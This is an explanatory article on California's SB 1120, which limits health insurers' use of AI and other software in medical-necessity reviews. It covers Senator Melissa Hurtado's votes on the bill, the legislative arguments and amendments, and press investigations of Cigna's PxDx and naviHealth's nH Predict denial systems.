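# Melissa Hurtado, California's SB 1120 and the reports of algorithmic health insurance denials

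## What does SB 1120 require, and what was Melissa Hurtado's part in it?

Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, is a California law that restricts how health insurers use artificial intelligence and other software when deciding whether a patient needs the care a doctor has requested. Under its central rule, only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional, not software, may refuse, delay or alter care on medical grounds. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 28 September 2024, and Palo Alto Online's *Becker bill targets use of AI in denying health claims* gave January 2025 as its starting date.

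Josh Becker, a Democratic state senator from Menlo Park, carried the bill as its author. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) names one coauthor, Senator Susan Rubio. The California Medical Association was the sponsor, which in California means an outside organisation that backs a bill. It represents about 50,000 physicians, according to a press release from the Office of Senator Josh Becker, *Assembly Committee Unanimously Approves the Physicians Make Decisions Act*. Melissa Hurtado's documented part was voting for the bill. A Democratic state senator from Bakersfield, she was neither its author nor a coauthor.

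Hurtado first voted for the bill on 10 April 2024, when the Senate Health Committee approved it 11 to 0. *Vote on SB 1120* (2024), from the state legislation database Open States, lists nine Democrats and two Republicans in favour, with Hurtado and Rubio among the nine. The full Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 on 23 May, and *SB 1120* (2024), from the news organisation CalMatters, lists Hurtado among the ayes. The Assembly then amended the bill, so it needed another Senate vote. On 31 August the Senate agreed to the amendments 40 to 0. The Senate has 40 seats, so that count must include Hurtado.

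It is hard to infer Hurtado's reasons from her votes because every committee and floor vote to pass the bill was unanimous. Open States' *SB 1120* (2024) records that in May the Senate took up the bill on the special consent calendar, a list for bills it expects to pass without dispute. The committee and floor analyses give Becker's and the sponsor's reasons but contain no statement by Hurtado, and her votes don't show that she shared those reasons.

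Hurtado has introduced bills of her own on algorithms. In 2024 she wrote SB 1154, which proposed banning pricing algorithms (software that sets or recommends prices) that draw on competitors' nonpublic data, and requiring businesses with at least $5 million in annual revenue to tell customers when an algorithm had set or recommended a price. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *California Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act of 2024* (2024), she argued that such algorithms "open the door to collusion and price-fixing among businesses" and that disclosure would make pricing more transparent and accountable. One group, Oakland Privacy, supported the bill at that stage, and twelve business and technology groups opposed it. Her SB 295, in 2025, would have banned the use of a pricing algorithm by anyone who actually knew that it incorporated competitor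 data. It failed to pass the Assembly by the end-of-session deadline, according to the California Hospital Association's *SB 295 (Hurtado, D-Bakersfield)*, a bill-tracker entry from one of its opponents. In February 2026 she introduced SB 1181, titled "Mental health: artificial intelligence effects on youth". The California Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2026) for 19 February lists the bill as back from the printer and open to Senate action after 21 March. Her stated reasons for SB 1154 concern competition between sellers, so they don't show what she thought about doctors, insurers and SB 1120.

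### One request, from doctor to appeal

A California patient's insurer may require a surgeon to get its approval before replacing the patient's worn hip, a step called prior authorization. Emergencies are exempt. Insurers use prior authorization to avoid paying for unnecessary care, which helps keep premiums down, according to the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health policy research organisation cited in an Assembly analysis on the CalMatters page. The analysis also lists complaints that patients struggle to find out which services need approval and what criteria apply, that slow decisions delay treatment, and that an improper denial may leave a patient to pay the bill or go without care.

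Prior authorization is one form of utilization review, in which an insurer checks whether requested care is medically necessary. The check can come before treatment, during it ("concurrent" review) or after it ("retrospective" review). Medical necessity is the standard that care must meet, given the patient's condition, for the insurer to cover it. For example, an insurer is deciding medical necessity when it refuses a hip operation because it judges that physiotherapy would be enough, but not when it refuses because the patient's policy has lapsed.

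The surgeon sends the request, and the insurer compares it with written criteria, which state law requires to be based on clinical principles. The insurer may ask the surgeon only for information it reasonably needs. It must decide within five business days of receiving that information, or within 72 hours if the patient faces an imminent and serious threat to health. If the insurer cannot meet the deadline because it still lacks a document or wants an expert's opinion or a further test, it must write to both the surgeon and the patient to explain the delay and give the date on which it expects to decide.

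Whether the insurer approves or refuses the operation, it must tell the surgeon within 24 hours of deciding. If it refuses, the patient must receive a written notice within two business days. The notice must explain the decision, describe the criteria the insurer used and give the clinical reasons. The surgeon's copy must also include the name and direct telephone number of the health professional responsible for the refusal, so that the surgeon can call to dispute it. An insurer reviewing care that is under way may not end it until it has notified the treating doctor and that doctor has agreed to a suitable care plan. For care that is already over, the insurer must give its decision within 30 days of receiving the information it needs.

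The patient can then file a grievance with the insurer, and the refusal notice has to explain how. Patients can also seek independent medical review, a state-run appeal in which an outside clinician judges the dispute. This review is available when an insurer denies, changes or delays a requested service, will not pay for emergency treatment, or refuses an experimental therapy for a serious condition. A physician reviewer must hold an unrestricted licence and a board certification that suits the condition or treatment. The reviewer assesses whether the service was medically necessary for the individual patient, and can rely on peer-reviewed research, professional standards or expert opinion, among other grounds.

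These steps all predate SB 1120, as does the division of oversight between two regulators. The Department of Managed Health Care oversees "health care service plans" under the Knox-Keene Act of 1975, and the Department of Insurance oversees "disability insurers", a legal category that includes health insurers. SB 1120 therefore amends the Health and Safety Code for the plans and the Insurance Code for the insurers. The details that follow come from the Health and Safety Code.

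### The rules for software

As enacted, SB 1120 applies to a plan that uses "an artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" in utilization review based wholly or partly on medical necessity. A plan has the same duties if it hires a contractor that uses such a tool for that review. The statute defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that varies in autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. It leaves "algorithm" and "other software tool" undefined. Because the law covers these too, a plan cannot avoid the rules by showing that its program follows a fixed list of instructions and has learned nothing from data.

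Several of the rules concern the information the tool uses. It must base its determination, as applicable, on the patient's medical or other clinical history, the individual circumstances as the requesting provider presents them, and other relevant information in the clinical record. It may not rely "solely on a group dataset". In the hip case, a program could compare the patient with thousands of earlier hip patients, but it could not base its output on that comparison alone. The word "solely" leaves plans a good deal of room, because the statute does not limit how much weight the group data may carry once the tool also uses the individual record.

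The bill also limits what the tool may do. The tool must not supplant health care providers' decision-making. Its use must not discriminate against patients, directly or indirectly, in violation of state or federal law, and plans must apply it fairly and equitably, in line with any guidance from the federal Department of Health and Human Services. It also must not "directly or indirectly cause harm to the enrollee", meaning the patient the plan covers. Read literally, this last rule is the most sweeping in the bill, since a mistaken recommendation that delays an operation could count as indirect harm. But the statute does not define harm or specify when a tool goes from influencing a decision to supplanting the person making it.

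SB 1120 also requires that the tool be open to inspection, for audits and compliance reviews, by the Department of Managed Health Care and the Department of Health Care Services, which runs Medi-Cal, the state's health programme for people with low incomes. Plans must periodically review the tool's performance, use and outcomes and revise it "to maximize accuracy and reliability". The law sets no interval for these reviews and no maximum error rate. Patient data may be used only for its intended and stated purpose, consistent with state and federal privacy law.

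Plans must also describe the use and oversight of the tool in their written policies and procedures. Older provisions of the same statute require a plan to file those policies with the regulator and disclose them to any member of the public who asks, so a patient could learn that a plan uses software in its reviews. It is harder to learn whether software played a part in a particular refusal, because the statute does not expressly require the refusal notice to mention it.

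The central rule is that a tool, even one that meets all these conditions, "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care when medical necessity is any part of the reason. Only a licensed physician, or a licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues at hand, may determine medical necessity. That person must do so "by reviewing and considering" the requesting provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the individual circumstances. A program may still sort requests, compare them with criteria and recommend an outcome.

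The statute is less clear about whether a program may approve a request without a clinician. The ban covers denials, delays and modifications, and an older provision allows for approvals by ordinary plan staff, which suggests that a program may. Yet the statute also reserves every "determination of medical necessity" to licensed professionals, and an approval is arguably such a determination. The wording does not settle the question, but the first reading seems better because Becker presented the bill as a remedy for wrongful denials.

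### What was new in 2024

Before SB 1120, California already reserved medical denials to licensed professionals. Under the older rule, which the bill left in place, "no individual" other than a licensed physician or a competent licensed health professional may deny or modify a request for reasons of medical necessity. Plans also already needed a medical director responsible for the review process and an internal procedure for checking their own compliance. An insurer that let a program refuse hip operations with no clinician involved would have had trouble showing that it complied with the law in 2023. Accounts that describe SB 1120 as California's first requirement for a human decision therefore overstate what it changed.

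The older rule restricted which individuals could refuse care but did not mention software. It did little to address refusals that a program had in effect produced and a doctor had merely signed, because the insurer could point to the signature. SB 1120 closes some of that gap by explicitly prohibiting such software from denying care. I think the requirement to review and consider the patient's own history and circumstances does more than the ban itself, because it gives a regulator something to check besides the signature.

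 It sets no minimum time for the review, however, and does not require the professional to record how it was done.

The older rule requires a professional for decisions to deny or modify a request, and the bill added decisions to delay one. For a patient waiting on surgery, a delay can amount to much the same thing as a refusal. The earlier statute had no specific counterpart to the bill's duties for the tool itself, which include limits on group data and periodic review of outcomes. Before 2025 a regulator could already examine how a plan reviewed requests, and SB 1120 added an express right to inspect the software.

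## What was the case for the bill, and how did insurers answer it?

Senator Josh Becker argued for SB 1120 in a June 2024 press release from his office. He said that an algorithm is not equipped to make medical decisions because it "does not fully know and understand a patient's medical history and needs". According to the release, wrongful denials based on algorithms can lead to serious illness and even death. Becker presented the bill as a set of safeguards that would still let insurers use AI.

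A human reviewer may also lack the patient's medical history, because an insurer's doctor typically works from the file that the requesting doctor sends and has never met the patient. Becker's argument therefore supports requiring software to use the patient's own record at least as well as it supports requiring a human to decide. Refusing necessary care can kill, but the Legislature's analyses of the bill don't describe any death caused by an automated refusal or estimate how many there have been.

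### The other supporters

Dr Anna Yap, a Sacramento emergency physician, testified for the California Medical Association, the bill's sponsor. According to the association's *CMA bill to ensure health plan use of AI doesn't interfere with...* (2024), Yap said that the Food and Drug Administration evaluates the AI models doctors use to detect cancer or choose a treatment, but that the tools insurers use to decide whether to pay for that treatment "have little independent oversight". SB 1120 only partly fixes this, because it does not require an outside body to test a tool before an insurer starts using it.

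The association also argued that without the bill, AI could deny patients essential care. This overstated the gap in existing law, because California already allowed only licensed professionals to deny care on medical grounds. The association's president, Dr Tanya Spirtos, called the bill a step towards "preserving the physician-patient relationship". But the physician who makes the final decision under SB 1120 acts for the insurer, and can still overrule the patient's doctor after considering that doctor's recommendation.

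Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, gave the most specific account of how the software might go wrong. In a passage quoted in the Assembly privacy committee's analysis, the group argued that people can enter data incorrectly or give a factor the wrong weight, and that an insurer may take time to update its program when treatment recommendations change. The law already required insurers to evaluate their criteria at least once a year, but a program could still be months out of date. The group also argued that software could make existing medical bias permanent and that some decisions need judgment "that goes beyond mathematical patterns".

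The committee's staff added two examples from medicine. In the first, a hospital trained models on the records of 15,000 pneumonia patients to identify those at greatest risk. One of the most accurate models recommended treating people with asthma as outpatients, because in the records they died less often than other patients. They died less often because doctors, knowing the danger, gave them extra care. The second example was a 2007 tool for estimating whether a woman who had given birth by caesarean could safely have a vaginal birth next time. A 2017 study found that it predicted lower success for Black and Latino patients than for white women, and according to the staff, doctors performed more caesareans on Black and Latino patients as a result. Neither tool belonged to an insurer, so the examples illustrate the risks of medical software in general. The caesarean case is also awkward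 for the bill's supporters, because doctors were making the decisions and the tool's bias still affected them.

In a letter supporting the bill, the California Hospital Association (2024), which represents more than 400 hospitals and health systems, gave an example much closer to the reported denials, that of a patient recovering in a skilled nursing facility. The association wrote that software can help an insurer predict how long the patient will stay, but that this prediction alone should not end coverage. It said the insurer should assess the patient's current condition and a qualified physician should confirm the decision. The association called both prior authorization and AI valuable tools that could support care planning. Hospitals and doctors earn money from care that insurers approve, so they had a financial interest in the bill as well as a clinical one.

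### Which reports did the backers cite?

Becker began his statement to the committees by citing "recent reports" of automated tools wrongly denying care. The legislative analyses, which CalMatters reproduces, identify few of those reports. Staff of the Senate Health Committee, where Hurtado first voted for the bill, wrote that Becker's office had supplied several articles. One described physicians who "rubber stamped" a computer's decisions and allegedly had to meet certain metrics. Another covered a class action accusing a company of failing to have a doctor determine coverage "in a thorough, fair, and objective manner". The staff did not name the companies or the publications.

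In a more specific analysis dated 2 July, the Assembly privacy committee's staff quoted a *Forbes* article about a class action accusing UnitedHealth of using nH Predict, a tool that predicts how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital, to cut off payment for older patients' care. They also quoted a June letter in which Senator Elizabeth Warren and other members of Congress asked the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs Medicare, to prohibit the use of AI in coverage denials until the agency had systematically reviewed the tools. By then the full Senate had passed the bill once.

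None of the committee or floor analyses mentions Cigna or Humana, or the news organisations ProPublica and STAT, which had published investigations of insurers' software in 2023. At the Assembly Health Committee's June hearing, Becker said that lawsuits "allege they've used AI to wrongfully deny essential care", according to the Mountain View Voice, a local newspaper, but the quoted remarks name no insurer. The newspaper's own reporter added the references to STAT, Humana and Cigna in December 2024, along with one to a US Senate report published that October, after Newsom had signed the bill. Becker may well have had the 2023 investigations in mind, but these documents don't show that the bill's backers cited them.

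### The denial figures

The analyses give no figure for how often insurers refuse care. Public discussion of the bill has included two figures on denied claims. The California Nurses Association said insurers denied about 26% of claims in California, and Becker said they denied more than 49 million claims nationwide in 2021. Becker's figure is a count, so calculating a denial rate from it would require the number of claims submitted. A claim is a request for payment, usually for care the patient has already received. Insurers deny claims for missing paperwork and lapsed policies as well as on medical grounds, and neither figure separates out the denials that involved AI.

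*Becker Announces the "Honoring Physician Decisions Act"*, a release from Senator Josh Becker's office promoting a 2025 bill to reduce prior authorization, later put denials at 850 million claims a year. That is about 17 times the 2021 figure, so the two counts almost certainly cover different sets of claims. The release added that fewer than 1% of patients appeal and that up to 75% of appeals succeed. At those rates, 1,000 denials would lead to fewer than ten appeals and at most seven reversals. The rates don't show whether the 990 or more unappealed denials were correct. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so one cannot apply the 75% success rate to those who didn't.

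The same caution applies to a figure from the July 2025 hearing on that bill, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Health* (2025). A California Hospital Association witness cited studies in which almost 82% of prior authorization denials were overturned on appeal. The figure is more relevant to SB 1120 than a count of unpaid claims because it covers requests for approval before treatment, but it doesn't separate automated reviews from ordinary ones either. A high overturn rate is a good reason to suspect that insurers refuse too much care, but showing that the software is to blame would require comparing similar requests reviewed with and without it.

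### The insurers' objections and the amendments

Three insurance trade groups raised concerns about the bill in April 2024 but did not yet oppose it. They were America's Health Insurance Plans, which is national, and two state groups, the California Association of Health Plans and the Association of California Life and Health Insurance Companies. The draft required a licensed physician to supervise AI tools that informed coverage decisions. The groups complained that it did not define "supervise" and suggested "monitor" instead. Becker agreed to delete the clause, but committee staff said that amendments on 1 April should already have removed it and that it had stayed in by mistake. The deletion may therefore not have been a concession to the insurers.

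By May the groups opposed the bill unless Becker amended it. They objected to a clause requiring anyone who refused, delayed or changed care to practise in the requesting doctor's specialty or a similar one. An orthopaedic surgeon's request for a hip replacement, for example, would have needed a reviewer with a similar background. The groups argued that existing law already required a competent professional and that the new condition would add costs. Doctors who disagreed with a refusal could already use independent medical review.

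The groups also wrote that insurers had used automated tools for years to save time and reduce paperwork, that health professionals monitored the tools, and that insurers did not use them "in isolation" to make decisions. This description conflicts with the allegations in the lawsuits, and the analyses contain no evidence for it. If it was accurate, the rule requiring a human decision would have changed little for insurers, which may be why they concentrated on the specialty clause.

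Independent medical review is a weaker answer than the groups suggested. It helps only patients who contest a refusal, and by Becker's figures very few do. It can correct a decision about one patient's hip, but it doesn't make the insurer fix a program that makes the same mistake in other cases.

The insurers had a better case against the clause on specialties. Assembly Health Committee staff recommended deleting it because it would have set a different standard for reviews that used AI than for reviews that did not. They also noted that in 2022 Newsom had vetoed a bill requiring a reviewer from a similar specialty for certain prescription drug appeals, saying it duplicated independent medical review. Becker dropped the clause in June.

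The day after the Assembly Health Committee approved the bill, Becker's office announced that it had "no opposition". The committee's analysis recorded all three insurer groups as opposed unless amended, but its formal list of opponents read "None on file". Becker's office may have relied on that list, or assumed that deleting the specialty clause had satisfied the groups. The privacy committee's July analysis was also inconsistent. Its summary described the insurers as objecting to any requirement that a licensed professional give final approval, but in the quoted letter they asked only for the removal of the specialty clause. By 28 August, Senate staff had no opposition on record.

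The state's Department of Finance opposed the bill because of its cost, warning that enforcement expenses could raise patients' premiums. The Department of Managed Health Care expected to spend about $2.4 million in the 2025–26 fiscal year, rising to $3.5 million a year by the end of the decade. By the department's rule of thumb, each extra $1 million could add two cents per member to the fees it charges full-service health plans, so $3.5 million could add about seven cents. This estimate excludes whatever insurers spend on additional reviews.

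In April the California Medical Association had highlighted the bill's list of characteristics on which the tools could not discriminate, including disability and life expectancy. The final bill replaced the list with a general reference to discrimination that violates state or federal law. The California Academy of Preventive Medicine asked that insurers get their medical or clinical director's approval before using AI criteria in prior authorization, but the Assembly amendments do not include this.

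Late changes also strengthened the bill. The July version required a licensed professional to make any medical denial, and the August version also explicitly banned software from doing so. Under the July version, the reviewer had only to consider the requesting doctor's recommendation, whereas the enacted law requires "reviewing and considering" it.

### Is a doctor's decision enough?

The bill's backers mainly argued that a physician should have the final say. This protects patients only if the physician examines the case. Becker's office gave the Senate committee an article about rubber-stamping which suggests that some physicians do not, and a law that required only a doctor's approval would not protect their patients.

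A doctor can also read the file and still defer to the software. If a program recommends refusing a hip operation, the reviewer may look mainly for reasons to agree, especially when many other cases are waiting. The US Senate report of October 2024, which the Mountain View Voice quoted, warned that nurses and doctors may face pressure to rubber-stamp an algorithm's recommendations even when an insurer uses it only to approve care. The American Medical Association's policy, which the Senate Health Committee's staff summarised, called for insurers to use clinical criteria, involve reviewers with relevant expertise and offer no incentives to deny care. SB 1120 does not limit reviewers' workloads or targets. However, an older California law requires health plans to show that financial and administrative management does not hinder medical decisions, and a regulator could use it to challenge extreme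 targets.

Requiring a physician still has some value. Doctors' time costs money, so mass refusals become more expensive if a doctor actually reads each file. The refusal notice sent to the requesting doctor must also name the professional responsible, so the requesting doctor knows whom to call and question. These benefits are likely to be small where an insurer can meet the requirement by having a doctor glance at a screen for a few seconds.

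SB 1120 does not specify how much weight the reviewer may give to the software's recommendation. A 2026 federal proposal tries to address this more directly. *Doctors Not AI Act of 2026* (Skeete, 2026) summarises the bill, which would bar insurers from presuming that an AI tool's output is valid and require the human reviewer to evaluate the patient independently. Denial notices would have to disclose whether the insurer used AI, what role it played and the reviewer's credentials.

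## What did reporters find out about PxDx and nH Predict?

In 2023, two news investigations described how American health insurers used software to refuse payment. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum examined PxDx, which Cigna used to check bills for low-cost tests and procedures. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT examined nH Predict, the naviHealth tool named in the UnitedHealth class action. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces their four articles. Both investigations are relevant to SB 1120's central rule because a doctor made the final refusal in each system, and the reporters asked how much work that doctor had done before refusing.

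### PxDx

PxDx stands for "procedure to diagnosis". After a patient had received a test, the doctor billed Cigna using one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. Cigna's software then checked whether the diagnosis was on a list of those for which the company considered the procedure medically necessary. If it was, Cigna paid automatically. If it wasn't, the claim went to a medical director, a doctor who reviews claims for Cigna. Former employees said that medical directors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. The patient then received a letter with a medical director's signature.

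Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received such a letter after a blood test in autumn 2021. His doctor suspected that a lack of vitamin D was causing his bone pain, and the test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not medically necessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would probably have needed a test to document one. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. A list of approved diagnoses can work badly for this kind of test because doctors often order tests to find a diagnosis.

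ProPublica's March 2023 article, *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, relied on internal Cigna documents and on interviews with former doctors and executives, several of them anonymous. One spreadsheet listed the number of PxDx cases each medical director had handled, and the former doctors said these were all denials. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Dr Cheryl Dopke, who signed van Terheyden's first letter, rejected 121,000 claims in January and February, which would take about 40 hours at that speed. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 cases. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so if the former doctors described the spreadsheet correctly, the medical directors were signing these denials without reviewing the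 claims. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

Dr Alan Muney, whose team created PxDx, explained that Cigna wanted it because it made small claims cheap to refuse. An ordinary medical refusal involved a nurse and then a medical director and could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it had been cheaper to pay small claims than to review them. Muney said that Cigna had a right to deny these claims, and that reviewing each one by hand would require many more doctors and add to the cost of medicine.

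In 2014, Cigna paid every claim for a test for nerve damage without review. In a presentation that year, Cigna officials estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. They warned of "a negative customer experience", but Cigna added the test. In another document, the company estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

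### Cigna's reply

Cigna called the investigation "biased and incomplete" and denied that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them. In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a simple way to pay doctors faster, which it used for about 50 low-cost procedures such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests. It said the software matched codes against publicly posted policies and was "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". Cigna also said that because the review came after treatment, it did not deny anyone care, and that most patients whose claims failed would owe nothing extra because providers in its network should not bill them for the refused service.

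In a longer statement on its website, Cigna said that it automatically paid 94% of the claims it checked with PxDx, and that the refusals made up less than 1% of all its claims. It said that doctors could appeal a refusal or resubmit the claim with an updated diagnosis code. According to Cigna, medical directors reviewed the claims whose codes did not match, were available to discuss them with the treating doctor and had no incentive to refuse them. Cigna also said that the savings went to the employers and other clients who paid for the plans, and that Medicare and other insurers used similar processes.

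Cigna's percentages are compatible with ProPublica's count. If 300,000 refusals were 6% of the claims that went through PxDx, the system handled about five million claims in those two months. Cigna was right that PxDx, as ProPublica described it, did not use AI. It was a very simple algorithm that looked up codes on a list. The main complaint was that doctors signed the results without looking at the cases.

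Other parts of the reply are less convincing. PxDx cannot have sped up payment for the nerve test, because Cigna was already paying those claims without review. According to the 2014 presentation, patients might face higher out-of-pocket costs, and van Terheyden did receive a bill. ProPublica reported that Medicare's automatic system blocks wrongly coded claims but does not reject claims on medical grounds, as Cigna did in its letter to van Terheyden. Most importantly, Cigna said that medical directors reviewed the mismatched claims, while Muney said that no doctor or nurse did. Cigna did not explain in its statements what a review involved or how long it took.

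In a May 2023 follow-up, ProPublica reported that Cigna had given no evidence of how much it had saved or passed on to clients. The California Department of Insurance said it was "looking closely" at how insurers handled claims, and a US House committee asked Cigna for its legal analyses of PxDx. The committee's chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, pointed out that people in Cigna's Medicare plans appealed about one in five prior authorization denials and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded. Those cases concerned approval before treatment, so they don't show how many PxDx refusals were wrong.

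### nH Predict

naviHealth manages care after hospital for Medicare Advantage plans, which are private health plans that the federal government pays and regulates to provide Medicare benefits. Its clients included UnitedHealthcare, Humana and many regional insurers, and its work potentially affected more than 15 million people. Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group, bought naviHealth in May 2020, making it a sister company of UnitedHealthcare.

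A naviHealth case manager, often a nurse or therapist, entered the patient's diagnosis, other medical problems, age and living situation. They also answered questions about what the patient could do, such as eat with a spoon or understand a newspaper. nH Predict then compared the patient with similar people in a database of six million past patients. It produced a six-page report that estimated the patient's care needs and length of stay and gave a target discharge date. naviHealth ran the program while the patient was in the hospital and again after they arrived at a nursing home.

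As the target date approached, the case manager gathered the medical records and either asked for more days or recommended ending payment. One of naviHealth's physician reviewers made the final decision. If the physician decided against more days, the patient received a notice that payment would stop and could appeal to an outside Medicare contractor. A Wisconsin lawyer who represented patients said these patients were never given the program's report. naviHealth said it routinely shared the findings, if not the report itself, with doctors and patients.

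In 2019, nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days in a nursing home. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day. According to medical notes from that month, she could not dress or use the toilet without help. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the estimate and said she no longer qualified for coverage. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that Walter was owed thousands of dollars.

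An estimate based on similar patients will be too short for many of them, even if it is right on average. Ruth Etzioni, a biostatistician, told STAT that the neediest patients would suffer most. The database may also contain stays that ended too early. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, pointed out that some people leave nursing homes because they can no longer pay. A program trained on their records could underestimate how much care similar patients need. naviHealth could not point to any peer-reviewed study of the program's accuracy. But several former employees found it useful for understanding patients' needs and objected only to how managers used it.

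### From estimate to target

Former employees said managers began treating the estimate as a deadline after Optum bought naviHealth. Confidential documents show that in 2022 naviHealth told case managers to aim to keep nursing home stays within 3% of the predicted length. In 2023 the company cut the margin to less than 1%.

The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so one patient could stay longer if others left early. If the program predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, together they could stay 101. For 27 patients with predicted stays of 17 days each, the 1% margin would allow less than five extra days for the whole group. If one patient needed another week, the case manager would go over the target unless someone else went home early.

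Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said naviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late. She and two other former case managers said the company denied most of their requests for longer stays. According to a training document, if a nurse argued that a patient was not safe to leave, staff were to explain that the program had compared the patient with similar people, and to ask, "Why would this patient be any different?"

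The reporting is less clear about the physicians' role. In internal messages from 2021, employees complained that physicians had ended payment for patients whom staff had marked as not ready to leave, including two who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor said that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". The remark resembles the allegation against Cigna's doctors, but it concerns only one physician, and STAT published no figures on how long naviHealth's physicians spent on each case.

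Patients who won an appeal could soon face another denial. Michelle Freed's mother, who had a UnitedHealth plan, was recovering from an infection and a coma in a northern California nursing home. Freed said naviHealth would end payment, the nursing home would appeal successfully, and a new denial would arrive the following week. Her mother eventually went home still using a feeding tube for 15 hours a day. A naviHealth spokesperson said the company could deny payment again because an obstacle to going home had been resolved, or because it disagreed with the Medicare contractor's ruling.

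Some of the restrictions STAT uncovered did not depend on nH Predict. Until November 2023, written rules prevented frontline staff from approving rehabilitation for most people who already lived in nursing homes. Staff had to send those requests to physicians, who usually refused them, according to one current and one former employee. naviHealth said these cases were complex enough to need a physician.

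UnitedHealth rejected as "false" the allegation that naviHealth used a tool to deny care or gave employees incentives to do so. It said that medical directors made all refusals based on Medicare's criteria. According to naviHealth, the 1% target was one of several performance measures and did not apply to any individual patient's care. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the predictions "are estimates only". These replies are consistent with a physician making every final decision, but they don't explain why the company needed such a narrow target if the predictions were only a guide.

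### The Senate figures

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), the US Senate report that warned of rubber-stamping, examined Medicare Advantage denials. The majority staff of the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published it on 17 October 2024, too late to influence SB 1120. It drew on more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna. Together the three companies covered nearly 60% of people in Medicare Advantage.

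The staff obtained denial rates for prior authorization requests to enter three kinds of facility. Skilled nursing facilities provide short-term nursing and therapy, inpatient rehabilitation facilities provide more intensive therapy, and long-term acute care hospitals treat patients who remain critically ill for a long time.

| Insurer and facility | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
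| UnitedHealthcare: skilled nursing | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| UnitedHealthcare: rehabilitation | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| UnitedHealthcare: long-term acute | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Humana: skilled nursing | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| Humana: rehabilitation | 55.4% | 42.3% | 49.5% | 51.3% |
| Humana: long-term acute | 57.3% | 39.9% | 49.5% | 61.4% |
| CVS: skilled nursing | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |
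| CVS: rehabilitation | 39.3% | 37.9% | 45.9% | 48.1% |
| CVS: long-term acute | 61.7% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 72.5% |

UnitedHealthcare's rates rose the most. It denied 8.7% of requests across the three kinds of facility in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022, while its denial rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%. Its rate for skilled nursing facilities rose ninefold, and 2022 was the first full year in which naviHealth managed this care for the company.

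The timing suggests that naviHealth contributed, but other figures in the table don't fit that explanation neatly. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing nearly tripled in 2020, the year before the company began moving this work to naviHealth. Humana had a contract with naviHealth from 2017, and its rate was slightly lower in 2022 than in 2019, though it suspended some prior authorization requirements during the pandemic. CVS denied a larger share of skilled nursing requests than either company in every year.

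The figures count refusals to admit patients, whereas STAT mostly described naviHealth ending payment for patients who were already in a facility. A UnitedHealthcare presentation from January 2022 described a naviHealth coordinator using nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement after a hospital stay. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the presentation was mistaken if it implied that the program decided admissions. Two of STAT's sources said naviHealth had used the program to screen admission requests until the summer of 2023.

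The clearest evidence on automation concerns another UnitedHealthcare program, which approved some requests automatically and set others aside for staff. Minutes from 2021 record that testing had produced faster reviews and "an increase in adverse determination rate", meaning more denials. The company attributed the increase to evidence the original reviewers had overlooked. The minutes don't show whether the software helped clinicians find valid reasons to refuse requests or encouraged them to refuse care that patients needed. Either way, software that cannot refuse requests itself may still lead people to refuse more of them.

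CVS's documents suggest a financial motive. In 2021 the company began using AI to reduce spending on skilled nursing facilities, and within seven months it projected that an expanded version would save more than $77 million over three years. Insurers can also increase denials without software. Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions that stressed the hospitals' cost and taught reviewers how to explain denials. The subcommittee's staff could not tell how far Humana used automation to deny requests, but they called the denial data troubling whether software or people had made the decisions.

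A UnitedHealthcare spokesperson said the staff had mischaracterised the company's practices and ignored federal criteria that required closer scrutiny of this care, according to *Medicare Advantage plans 'intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits'* in Becker's Hospital Review. Like the figures quoted in the debate over SB 1120, the denial rates don't show how many refusals were wrong or which ones involved software. They also don't include separate figures for California.

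Newer data leave the same gap. In June 2026 the inspector general of the federal health department published two reports on prior authorization at 19 Medicare Advantage insurers. Together the insurers denied 12% of requests for skilled nursing facilities in June 2024, and nearly all the denials that patients or providers appealed were overturned, according to Becker's *Senators press UnitedHealth, Humana, CVS on AI-driven Medicare Advantage coverage decisions*. UnitedHealthcare replied that successful appeals often reflect new or more complete information.

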